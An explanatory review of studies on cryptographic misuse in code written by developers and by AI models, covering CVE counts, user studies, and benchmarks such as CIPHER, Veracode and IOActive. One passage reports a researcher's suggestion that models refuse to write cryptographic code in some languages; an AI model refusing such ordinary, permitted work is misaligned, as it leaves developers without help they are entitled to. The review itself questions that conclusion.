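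In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 337 published vulnerabilities that were classed as cryptographic issues in the CVE list between January 2011 and May 2014. They dropped 68, mostly bugs that could crash a program without exposing anything. Of the remaining 269, 83% were in applications and 17% in cryptographic libraries. In most cases, then, the library worked properly and the application either used it wrongly or didn't use it.

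| Type of vulnerability | Number (of 269) |
|---|---|
| Data sent, stored or logged without encryption | 79 |
| Missing or inadequate certificate checks | 42 |
| Weak cipher or hash | 37 |
| Key written into the program | 26 |
| Secure or ordinary generator with a guessable seed | 17 |
| Generator unsuitable for secrets | 4 |

The last row, which includes generating tokens with an ordinary PRNG, is surprisingly small. Lazar and colleagues write that developers "can easily mistake" a statistical generator for a secure one, which suggests they did not think the mistake was rare. A vulnerability gets into the CVE list only if somebody notices and reports it. Anyone who inspects the traffic can see a password sent without encryption, but a token from `random` looks the same as a safe one.

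### Five Python packages compared

Counts of insecure code in finished software don't show why programmers chose it. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues had 256 Python developers each attempt a few tasks with one of five packages. Three of the packages, `cryptography`, PyNaCl and Keyczar, were designed to be easy to use. The developers of the other two, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, made no such claim.

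The researchers emailed over 52,000 contributors to Python projects on GitHub, offering no payment and not mentioning security in the invitation. About three-quarters of those who finished wrote code as part of their main job, and about the same share had no security background. Some participants had to generate a key, store it in a password-protected file and encrypt text with it. Others had to do similar tasks with public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and also check a certificate.

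The instructions described an app for volunteers who document problems such as child labour and might have their devices confiscated, so participants had reason to think about security. Even so, in about 20% of the working solutions, the developer believed the code was secure but the researchers found that it wasn't.

Code written with PyCrypto and M2Crypto was the least secure, and code written with Keyczar was the most secure. But the researchers scored security only for solutions that worked, and only 13.7% of the public-key solutions written with Keyczar worked. Keyczar users were also about half as likely as PyCrypto users to get through all the tasks. Keyczar's good score may partly reflect the skill and patience of the participants who remained.

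Users of the `cryptography` package did well on security with symmetric encryption but badly with public-key encryption. The package has a simple recipe for symmetric encryption, while some of the public-key tasks required its lower layer, where programmers choose the settings themselves. The same developers wrote the documentation for both, so the number of choices probably explains much of the difference.

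Years of Python experience didn't predict whether a programmer's code worked or was secure. Programmers with a security background were more likely to write secure code, but no more likely to get it working.

The marking was lenient by current standards. The researchers accepted AES in CBC or counter mode without authentication, and PBKDF2 with 10,000 iterations. The participants were unpaid volunteers who were more active on GitHub than the average person invited. The researchers also gave everyone a cryptographic package and a task that called for it, so the experiment didn't test whether programmers realise when they need one.

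### Defaults, documentation and copied code

A programmer who writes `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` has chosen a sensible cipher but may not know that there is also a mode to choose. Egele and colleagues found that the documentation for Java's `Cipher` class mentioned that programmers could request a mode, but not that the default was ECB. The researchers suggested either changing the default or banning calls that omit the mode. A ban would at least make programmers look up the options.

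According to Acar and colleagues, PyCrypto's documentation did not warn against the default ECB mode or an empty IV, and it described DES, an older and weaker cipher, as secure. Yet participants in their study rated PyCrypto as more usable than Keyczar, which has a simple interface but poor documentation. Good documentation and code examples helped participants write working programs even with a complicated package, but didn't make those programs more secure.

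Warnings don't always help either. `SecureRandom` was the only function Egele and colleagues studied whose documentation properly discussed security, including the risks of setting a seed. Even so, 1,629 apps gave it a constant seed, and 1,588 of them broke only one other rule, the one against ECB. Their developers most likely copied the same example, since so many people are unlikely to have made the same two mistakes independently.

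Nadi, Krüger and colleagues, in *Jumping Through Hoops*, suggest why programmers look for examples to copy. They studied 100 of the most viewed questions about Java cryptography on Stack Overflow, of which 93 were relevant. In 53 of these, the person asking knew roughly what kind of cryptography they needed but couldn't work out how to use the functions. In another 14, the person lacked the background knowledge. One person wanted to decrypt a SHA-256 hash, which is impossible.

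The researchers also surveyed 48 developers in two groups. In the larger group of 37, most rated themselves knowledgeable about cryptography, but 65% found their most-used library hard to use. Of the 21 who described the obstacles, ten complained that the functions were too low-level and nine that the documentation was poor, mostly because it lacked useful examples. One called the ECB default misleading.

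People usually post a question when their code fails, so a developer whose program encrypts and decrypts correctly in ECB mode sees no reason to ask. Nadi and colleagues' results therefore show why programmers look for help, but not whether the help they find is secure.

For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow. They used a machine-learning classifier to judge which of the site's snippets were insecure, and static analysis to find the snippets in apps. Of the apps, 15.4% contained such code, and 97.9% of those, about 196,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet, according to the study's page at Fraunhofer AISEC, the lead author's institute.

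The classifier will have misjudged some snippets. A match also doesn't prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, since the developer and the poster may have used the same manual or tutorial. The source of the insecure code makes no difference to an app's users, but it matters for prevention, because correcting answers on one website won't help developers who found the same code elsewhere.

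### Passing tests and familiar functions

A programmer who copies an insecure example will usually test it, and the tests will pass. Lazar and colleagues explain that cryptographic bugs in applications are hard to test for because they break a complex requirement without crashing the program. Even tests written by experts can miss them. Several implementations of old password-hashing functions went wrong only on non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters. The standard test data often had no such characters, and the same type of bug turned up in 1996, 2011 and 2012.

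Egele and colleagues traced two years of changes to an open-source password manager with between 100,000 and 500,000 installations. Its developer tried to get the encryption right without useful feedback, since every version could store a password and return it correctly. The first versions encrypted passwords with AES in ECB mode and put two random bytes in front of each one, which hid repetition only in the first block. The developer later switched to CBC but wrote a constant IV into the program. Later versions generated a random IV each time, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of `SecureRandom`.

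The last of these mistakes is the Java equivalent of using Python's `random` module for secrets. D'Aprano calls that module an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for a hazard that draws people in, such as an unfenced swimming pool. Beginners learn about `random` early, often when writing a guess-the-number game, so they already know it when they later need to generate a password. Before the `secrets` module existed, the safe alternatives were `os.urandom`, whose name is obscure to newcomers, and the less familiar `SystemRandom` class.

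Familiarity is a convincing explanation, but it has less evidence than the others. D'Aprano relied on search results and the experience of other developers. None of the field counts isolates Python's `random`, and Acar and colleagues didn't ask anyone to create a token without a cryptographic package. An experiment could test the idea by asking programmers to write code that generates a reset token and recording which module they import.

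### Working with an AI assistant

Programmers can now ask a language model for an example instead of searching for one. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who didn't, assigning them to the groups at random. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web, and everyone knew the problems were security-related. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that has long been superseded.

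One task was to write two Python functions to encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key. The researchers called a solution partially secure if it lacked authentication or handled padding badly, and insecure if it used an unsafe cipher, mode or package.

| Encryption task | With assistant (33 people) | Without assistant (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 7 | 6 |
| Partially secure | 5 | 4 |
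| Insecure | 17 | 2 |
| Impossible to judge, or no usable answer | 4 | 2 |

Twelve participants with the assistant wrote working but insecure code, compared with one without it. Participants with the assistant were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. One participant received code that used AES in an authenticated mode but did not return the authentication tag. Because the encryption worked, the participant assumed nothing else was needed and submitted it.

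In a second Python task, participants had to sign a message so that others could verify who wrote it. Only one of the 33 people with the assistant did this securely, compared with three of the 14 without it. The most common mistake was using unsafe randomness, which came from the package the assistant had chosen. The documentation for such packages often includes a warning that they are insecure, but someone who gets the code from an assistant can use it without reading the documentation. One participant worked out from error messages that the code lacked an import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when they passed.

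The group with the assistant also did worse on two tasks about file access and databases, while results on a task in C were mixed. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study, also in C, that was inconclusive about whether an assistant made code less secure.

People with the assistant were more confident on average about the security of their answers to every question. Among those whose answers to the encryption task were insecure, people with the assistant rated their security 3.5 on average, and people without it 2.0. But only two people without the assistant had insecure answers, so the 2.0 average means very little. Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

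The statistical evidence for the overall effect is weaker than the abstract suggests. In a simple comparison, the difference in insecure encryption code had a p-value of 0.017, so a gap at least this large would arise about 1.7% of the time if the assistant had no effect. An analysis that adjusted for participants' background showed no significant effect of the assistant on any single task after correction for multiple comparisons. For all five tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 14 people in the comparison group, the study could have missed a real effect or exaggerated its size.

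The percentages also shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The study's model, codex-davinci-002, often answered in JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and participants had to copy its suggestions into a separate editor. The participants' behavior may be more relevant today. They knew the tasks involved security, but only 1% of their requests to the assistant mentioned it. In the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs directly into their code, compared with 9% for those who had some. Perry and colleagues released their interface and the participants' requests, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with a newer model.

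## A 2026 test of cryptographic Python written by seven models

Perry and colleagues studied the code people submit when an assistant helps them. Other researchers score the model's code directly. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, requested up to 25 completions of each and found a weakness in about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs.

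That 40% is weak evidence about cryptography. The researchers based most of their software scenarios on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and none of the scenarios targeted CWE-327 or CWE-338. The closest scenarios were three about storing passwords, where Copilot often used MD5 or a single round of SHA-256. Of the 61 programs it completed for these scenarios, 40 were flawed.

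The code already in the file greatly affected what Copilot wrote. Copilot hashed passwords badly in 18 of 20 programs when given only a general request, but in 5 of 21 when the file already imported `bcrypt`. It hard-coded credentials in 11 of 22 programs, but in only 1 of 22 when the file already read its database login from environment variables. One would expect this from a model that continues in the style of the existing code.

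In general security tests, cryptography still comes up mostly in password handling. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found 210 cases of poorly protected credentials, 21.1% of the flaws it identified. They included passwords stored as plain text or hashed without a salt.

### CIPHER's tasks and scoring

Manolov and colleagues published CIPHER, a benchmark devoted to cryptographic Python, in February 2026. Each of its 150 tasks has three versions. The insecure version asks for a particular flaw, the neutral version gives no security guidance, and the secure version tells the model to avoid the flaw. The requests below are an invented example of the format, for a task about constant IVs.

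| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Insecure | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. Use a fixed IV. |
| Neutral | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. |
| Secure | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. Use a new random IV for every message. |

The tasks cover 58 types of flaw, including weak randomness, hard-coded keys, unsafe password hashing and disabled certificate checks. Four of the seven models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three were small open models with about seven billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered each of the 450 prompts five times, which gave 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in all.

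GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the LLM judge. It was told that it would receive only the code, with numbered lines, and the list of flaws it could report. It had to quote the lines that supported each finding, and the scoring program discarded any finding without a quotation. It was told to ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as `secure_key`. It examined each program several times, and a majority vote decided the result. The scoring did not include running the programs.

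### Results by model and prompt

The judge found at least one flaw in 56.0% to 89.1% of each model's programs.

| Model | Insecure prompt | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | All prompts | Flaws per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 1.10 |
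| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 0.73 |
| All models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | | |

Across all models, the rate was only 5.2 percentage points lower when the prompt warned against a flaw than when it asked for one. The warning lowered the rate by 2.5 points compared with a neutral prompt. Gemini improved most, by 7.2 points, while CodeLlama got slightly worse and GPT-5.1 Codex hardly changed.

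Three of the four commercial models did worse with neutral prompts than with insecure ones, by about 8 points each for GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini and about 1 point for Claude. This may be because a plainly unsafe request leads a model to refuse or write a safer version. A refusal would probably count as a clean program, because the judge examines the whole response if it contains no separate block of code. The three small models all produced more flaws when asked to, as one would expect if they mostly followed the instruction.

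### Common flaws and rare ones

The researchers published counts for 18 types of flaw, which account for a little over half of the roughly 17,000 findings. Those counts don't include constant IVs or disabled certificate checks. The table gives totals for some of the idioms from earlier sections.

| Flaw | Four commercial models (9,000 programs) | Three small models (6,750 programs) |
|---|---|---|
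| Encryption without authentication | 2,228 | 2,104 |
| Hard-coded key | 1,002 | 457 |
| Weak derivation of a key from a password or other secret | 519 | 194 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 470 | 237 |
| Reused nonce | 213 | 42 |
| Comparing secrets with `==` or similar | 95 | 44 |
| MD5 or SHA-1 where they are unsafe | 51 | 155 |
| Weak randomness | 31 | 281 |

Encryption without authentication accounted for about a quarter of all findings. The commercial models had largely stopped using MD5, SHA-1 and weak random number generators, the idioms with the best-known warnings. They still often wrote keys into the source code and left encrypted data open to tampering. A programmer who searched their output for `random.choice` and `hashlib.md5` would therefore miss most of the problems.

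CIPHER has no separate figure for Python's `random` module. Its weak-randomness type covers `random` and any other source with too little entropy, and it mentions keys, IVs, nonces and salts but not reset tokens. CodeLlama produced 237 of the 312 findings of this type, GPT-5.1 produced 5, and GPT-5.1 Codex produced 4. The two low counts are encouraging, particularly since a third of the prompts were insecure, but they aren't a rate of misuse because many of the tasks may not have needed random values.

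In a later experiment, *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on ten kinds of cryptographic misuse in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. When a task required random values for cryptographic use, the models chose a CSPRNG in 58.0% to 68.7% of their programs. The rest include mixed and unclear cases as well as definite misuse.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. CIPHER's judge reported weak randomness in 21 of the model's 2,250 programs, or 0.9%. In Lu and colleagues' tasks on random values, the model's code was clearly secure only 63.8% of the time. Both results can be right because CIPHER covers every kind of cryptographic task, while Lu and colleagues' figure covers only tasks where the choice of random number generator matters. The larger commercial models may do much better on such tasks, but CIPHER's totals can't show by how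 much.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations. In the 3,032 conversations with code that used random numbers, a static analyser found 17 cases of weak random number generation, 15 in Java and 2 in Python. The low total is unsurprising, since most programs that use random numbers don't need to keep them secret. The analyser also reports only the patterns its rules describe, so it may have missed some reset tokens made with `random`.

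### Removing one flaw and leaving another

A secure prompt often removed the flaw it named but left others in the program. For example, the secure request about IVs above could produce this function.

```python
import os
from Crypto.Cipher import AES
from Crypto.Util.Padding import pad

def encrypt(key, message):
    iv = os.urandom(16)
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
    return iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(message, 16))
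```

The function follows the prompt but doesn't authenticate the encrypted data, so the judge would still report a flaw. AES-GCM would also have followed the prompt and avoided both problems.

CIPHER tentatively suggests that models respond to the specific constraint in a prompt without checking whether the whole design is secure. That fits the results, but the effect is small partly because the vulnerability rate counts flawed programs rather than individual flaws. A program with two flaws, a constant IV and no authentication, counts the same as the function above, which has one. The 2.5-point improvement therefore understates how much secure prompts helped with the flaws they named. The average number of flaws per program for each prompt version would measure that benefit better.

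Other studies have also found that security instructions have limited or inconsistent effects. When Pearce and colleagues added "in a secure manner" to a Python comment about a database query, Copilot wrote vulnerable code in 10 of 25 programs, compared with 6 of 25 without those words. A safe example helped far more. None of the 18 distinct completions was vulnerable when the file already contained a safe database function, but 17 of 18 were when it contained an unsafe one.

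Copilot in 2021 mainly completed text. Later models are better at following instructions, but instructing them to write secure code still has mixed results. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 prompts and found that security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%. The rate fell by 8 points for GPT-4o, stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose by 2 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Cryptographic tasks improved modestly, while memory-allocation flaws hardly changed.

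*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) tested several security instructions in prompts for Python code. One referred to published guidance such as OWASP's, another simply asked for secure code, and a third told the model to assume malicious users. The instructions had more effect on which weaknesses appeared than on the total number.

Naming the weakness in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it either. *SecureForge* (2026) gave frontier models prompts that referred to the CWE entries under test. The resulting programs were still vulnerable more than 13% of the time while passing their unit tests.

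Some researchers have reported larger benefits. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In work it cites by Tony and colleagues, security-focused prompting substantially reduced weaknesses in Python written by GPT models. In another experiment, on ten Python tasks, security instructions lowered the number and severity of weaknesses, though not equally for the two models tested. But Kharma and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in the total number of weaknesses across five models and four languages. On BaxBench, another security benchmark for generated code, a general security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not other models.

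These studies use different tasks and scorers, so their percentages aren't comparable. Together they suggest that a security instruction is worth adding because it takes little effort and sometimes helps, but that the code still needs the same review. For cryptographic code, it probably helps to ask for a complete design, such as authenticated encryption with a key read from outside the source file, instead of warning against a single mistake. CIPHER's secure prompts target one flaw at a time, so its results don't show how well asking for a complete design would work.

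### How reliable the vulnerability rates are

People checked the judge's verdicts on 210 programs. CIPHER describes these as 9.33% of the judged programs, but 210 is 9.33% of one model's 2,250 outputs and only 1.3% of all 15,750. If the sample was split equally among the seven models, it included 30 programs from each. If the judge were wrong on 10% of a model's programs, a sample of 30 could measure that error rate only to within about 11 percentage points.

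The audit found one recurring false alarm, in which the judge flagged hashing functions for also allowing SHA-384 or SHA-512 when the prompt had asked only for SHA-256. Both are sound hash functions, so offering them is harmless.

The developers argue that the judge's remaining errors mainly affect the absolute rates and not the comparisons between models, because the same judge scored every model. This assumes the judge makes similar mistakes on every model's code. They acknowledge elsewhere that GPT-4o might share blind spots with the newer GPT models it judged, which would affect the comparisons too.

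The most common finding also depends on the judge's instruction, "if authentication is missing, flag it". That rule is reasonable for new code, but Acar and colleagues accepted AES in CBC mode without authentication in their experiment with human programmers, and so did Lu and colleagues in their tests of models. Many of CIPHER's flawed programs would pass under either study's standard. The rule can also flag a function that is safe in context, for example if the calling program adds a MAC.

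Some of the other types are more debatable. CIPHER treats a program as flawed if it hard-codes one signature algorithm in a way that makes it difficult to change later. But hard-coding the algorithm can also be a sensible precaution, because it stops an attacker from making the program accept a weaker one. Another type covers passwords that stay in memory for too long, which programmers can't fully control because Python strings can't be overwritten. These two types produced only 60 findings, so removing them would hardly change the rates.

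CIPHER's rates are much higher than those of the security company Veracode. An important reason is that CIPHER checks each program against a list of 58 flaws, while Veracode's test looks for one kind of weakness in each program.

Long programs also have more places for a flaw. If each function independently has a 20% chance of containing one, a program with five functions will be flawed 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a program with one function, even though the code is of the same quality. CIPHER does not adjust its rates for length, which may partly explain why the small Qwen model came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last.

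The counts by type give this explanation some support. Qwen had more findings than GPT-5.1 for missing authentication (615 to 476), unsafe hashes (45 to 4) and weak randomness (21 to 5). It had fewer for hard-coded keys (88 to 206), predictable salts or nonces (26 to 71), weak key derivation (37 to 76) and reused nonces (5 to 80). A short program can avoid these last four flaws by leaving out the features in which they occur. For example, a program that never derives a key from a password can't use a predictable salt to do so.

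Some of Qwen's programs may not have worked, either. Lu and colleagues checked whether the same model's Python programs could be parsed, used real functions and connected the necessary steps. About 80% passed, and 58.6% both passed and avoided the one misuse that each task tested. CIPHER does not give a combined figure for validity and security.

CIPHER's margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The published standard error for GPT-5.1 is 1.0 percentage point, which matches the formula for 2,250 independent programs, but five programs written from the same prompt are likely to share flaws. If all five always had the same flaws, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The 33-point gap between Claude and Qwen is far too large to be sampling error, but the 2.5-point benefit of secure prompts is less certain.

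Newer versions of the commercial models in the test have since come out. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and by October 2026 Lu and colleagues were using GPT-5.6 to write example programs for their research. They tested only small models, mostly from 2024, so their results don't update CIPHER's figures for commercial models. CIPHER's developers have promised to release the tasks and the scoring program, which would let others repeat the test with current models and a better judge.

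## Industry tests of model-written code without security instructions

Security companies test models on a wider range of code than CIPHER covers, usually without security guidance. Veracode, which sells code scanners, has repeated the same test several times since July 2025, so its results partly show how models have changed. In the first round, more than 100 models introduced flaws in 45% of test cases.

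### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test's 80 tasks. Each is an unfinished function with a comment explaining what it should do, and a model can complete it securely or insecurely. For example, a model completing a function that encrypts a card number could use AES or the outdated DES.

The tasks cover Java, JavaScript, C# and Python and four classes of flaw, with five tasks for each pairing of language and flaw. The classes are weak cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327); SQL injection, in which a visitor's input changes a database command; cross-site scripting, in which the input runs as code in another visitor's browser; and log injection, in which the input adds false entries to a program's log. Veracode checks the completed functions with its own static analyser. The table shows the share that passed in 2026.

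| Round | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% | 62% |

Models did best on cryptography in all three rounds, but their success rate has hardly changed. It was already over 85% in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025).

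Veracode attributes this to models being good at recognising local patterns but bad at following data through a program. A model can avoid a weak algorithm just by writing a different name, such as `sha256` instead of `md5`, but to prevent log injection it has to work out which values came from a visitor and where they end up.

The company also attributes failures to old code in the training data. It offers this as a hypothesis for Java's pass rate in spring, which was 29% compared with 62% for Python, but gives no measurements of training data to support it.

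The test has only 80 tasks, so a few functions can change a score noticeably. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85% of the Python tasks in August 2026, up from 70% for GPT-5.5. There are 20 Python tasks, so if each model answered every task once, the 15-point gain amounts to three functions. Only five of the Python tasks involve cryptography, too few to say much about any single model, and the article gives no cryptography rate for either one.

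### The gain in October 2026

On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen six points to 62%, the first meaningful gain since the series began. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) checked the arithmetic and found reasons to treat the rise with caution.

Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the average can rise because stronger models joined the list, even if no model became safer. July's 56% may also be a different kind of average from October's 62%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes the July figure as covering more than 100 models since the programme began, while Vonk found that the October figure matches the average of that round's 18 scores.

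The published breakdowns don't match the overall rate either. Vonk calculated that the October rates average 50.4% across the four flaw classes and 52.9% across the four languages. If Veracode still uses five tasks for each combination and counts every answer equally, both averages should equal the overall rate. The earlier spring breakdowns have the same problem, averaging 49% and 51.5% against an overall rate of 55%.

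The breakdowns may include older models that the headline average leaves out. In October, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 62% for the same models. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) has a similar gap: large models averaged 53% and medium and small ones 51%, but no mixture of those groups can produce the headline average of 56%. If the flaw-class rates also include older models, the 87.4% for cryptography is weak evidence about the newest ones, because their rate could have changed a good deal without moving the average much.

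Comparing successive models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 49% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 73% a year later. The difference is about 19 tasks, which is too large to be luck. OpenAI's models improved less over the same year, from 70% for GPT-5 to 73% for GPT-6-Sol. The "previous high of 68%" in the October 2026 announcement is wrong by Veracode's own figures. GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in October 2025, so the record rose by one point, which is less than one task.

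Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results, because its scanner produces the scores and low scores help sell the scanner. Vonk notes that the company's October post favors a mid-tier model with its scanner over a top model without verification. He adds that he builds his own site with Claude Opus 5.5, so its high score supports his choice of tool. Outsiders would find the results easier to trust if Veracode published the weighting behind the headline, though its commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong.

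The series measures whether code is syntactically correct, which newer models achieve almost every time, but not whether it works. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of both function and security. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The models' answers worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for. Checkmarx, another company that sells security software, paid for the study and says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

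GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tasks but at most 36% of Kabanov's. Kabanov also required the code to work, but that explains only part of the gap, because at least 83% of the answers worked. Most of the rest must come from differences in the tasks and scoring.

### IOActive's 730 prompts

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a broader test by the security company IOActive. Flood wrote 730 requests in the style of a developer's everyday messages, with no security terms. The requests cover 27 programming and configuration languages, and 151 are for Python.

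Flood ran the requests on 23 models and four coding-tool setups, producing 19,710 programs. Automated detectors gave each program two points if it had adequate protection, one if the protection was incomplete and none if it had an exploitable flaw. The score for each of these 27 configurations is its share of the 1,460 possible points. The average score was 59.8%.

The 23 models without a coding tool scored between 54.1% and 62.8%. StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, scored highest. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5%, only 2.3 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations older.

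Part of the reason may be that some detectors check for protections that few models add unless asked. For example, 98.8% of the programs tested for rate limiting, a cap on how often someone can make a request, didn't have it. A flaw that nearly every model produces lowers all the scores and does little to separate good models from bad ones.

### Coding tools and temperature

The largest differences came from coding tools, which combine a model with their own instructions and software.

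| Model | Model alone | In a coding tool | Tool with added security instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 78.7% (Codex App) | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 63.4% (Claude Code) | not tested |

Codex App raised GPT-5.4's score by 19.2 points, and Flood then added a "security skill", a set of specialised instructions, that raised it by another 5.1. At one point, he describes the 5.1 points as the gain over the model alone, which would greatly understate the tool's effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the tool's built-in instructions, the extra steps before the final answer or something else helped. But it suggests that tests of a bare model may underrate the code developers get from the same model in a good tool.

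Flood also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one. In the results for 20 models, each model's score changed by 0.4 to 3.1 points across five temperatures from 0 to 1. Flood calls temperature a security parameter and reports that 70% of the models did better at higher temperatures.

This effect is small and may be partly chance. When Flood ran each model five times at a temperature of 1, its best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average. Those runs scored noticeably higher than the main temperature test, so he probably used different prompts, and the two ranges aren't directly comparable. His list of the best settings also includes the smaller DeepSeek Coder under both 0.5 and 1. This evidence suggests that a developer would gain little by adjusting the temperature.

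In 13.8% of individual tests, the same model got full marks in one run and none in another. A model might therefore use a safe function in one answer and an insecure idiom in another answer to the same request, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe too.

In a separate experiment, Flood gave nine models increasingly detailed security instructions. A request to "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven models and raised those of the two Claude models, by 5.8 and 3.8 points. Examples of secure and insecure code worked better, improving the scores of six of the nine, consistent with Pearce and colleagues' earlier result for Copilot.

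### Cryptography in IOActive's results

Flood's detectors found a flaw in 70.2% of the 756 programs in his "Insecure Crypto" category, a far higher rate than in Veracode's results, where about 13% of the cryptographic functions failed.

The 756 programs came from only 28 prompts, each answered by 27 configurations. In six languages, every program failed.

| Language | Prompts | Programs with a flaw |
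|---|---|---|
| Java | 3 | 81 of 81 |
| C++ | 2 | 54 of 54 |
| PHP | 2 | 54 of 54 |
| C# | 1 | 27 of 27 |
| Go | 1 | 27 of 27 |
| Rust | 1 | 27 of 27 |

Flood concludes that models should rely on high-level cryptographic packages in these languages or refuse to write such code. One prompt per language can't support such a broad conclusion. When every configuration fails the same prompt, including Codex App with its security instructions, the models may share a weakness. But the request might also be hard to satisfy without the flaw, or the detector might flag safe code too. Reading a few of the programs by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

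TypeScript had one prompt, and 25 of its 27 programs failed. By subtraction, about 51% of the programs from the remaining 17 prompts had a flaw, assuming Flood counted them in the same way. Cryptographic code was therefore often flawed outside the six worst languages too, though less than 70.2% of the time.

The result for Python is unclear. Flood concludes that Python's cryptographic code was vulnerable every time, but his tables give no count for it. The tables list 60.5% of all the Python programs as having a flaw of some kind, but other parts of his report give that figure as 43.4% and 33.7%. IOActive says it has published the prompts, programs and detectors, so other researchers could recount the flaws to settle this.

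### Why most programs pass Veracode's cryptography test and fail CIPHER

About 87% of the cryptographic functions in Veracode's test passed, while CIPHER's judge found at least one flaw in 74% of the programs written from neutral prompts. Both results can be right because CIPHER checks each program for many more types of flaw.

A program that encrypts a file with a password has to choose a cipher, a mode, a nonce, a salt, a key derivation function and a number of repetitions, among other things. Suppose a program makes ten such choices and a model gets each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

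0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

About 75% of such programs would have at least one flaw, and the average across all of them would be 1.3 flaws, compared with about 1.1 in CIPHER. The close match is partly luck, since nobody has measured how many choices a typical CIPHER program involves or how often models get each one right.

A model's choices also depend on one another. A model that uses Fernet gets the mode, IV and authentication right at once, while one that builds its own encryption from `AES.new` can get all three wrong. Flaws therefore cluster in the same programs, so more programs are free of flaws than the calculation predicts, even if the average number of flaws stays the same.

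The two tests' results are closer for weak algorithms. CIPHER's judge reported 51 unsafe uses of MD5 or SHA-1 in 9,000 programs from commercial models, or about 0.6%. Veracode's failure rate of 13% is higher partly because Veracode designed every cryptographic task to allow a weak choice, while many CIPHER tasks need no hash function.

The scoring methods probably widen the gap. Static analysers tend to miss flaws and LLM judges tend to report too many, so Veracode's pass rate and CIPHER's vulnerability rate may both be too high. Two models appear in all three tests, and their results show how much scores depend on the measure.

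| Model | Veracode, October 2025: tasks passed | IOActive: score | CIPHER, neutral prompts: programs without a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 55.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 57.1% | 14.3% |

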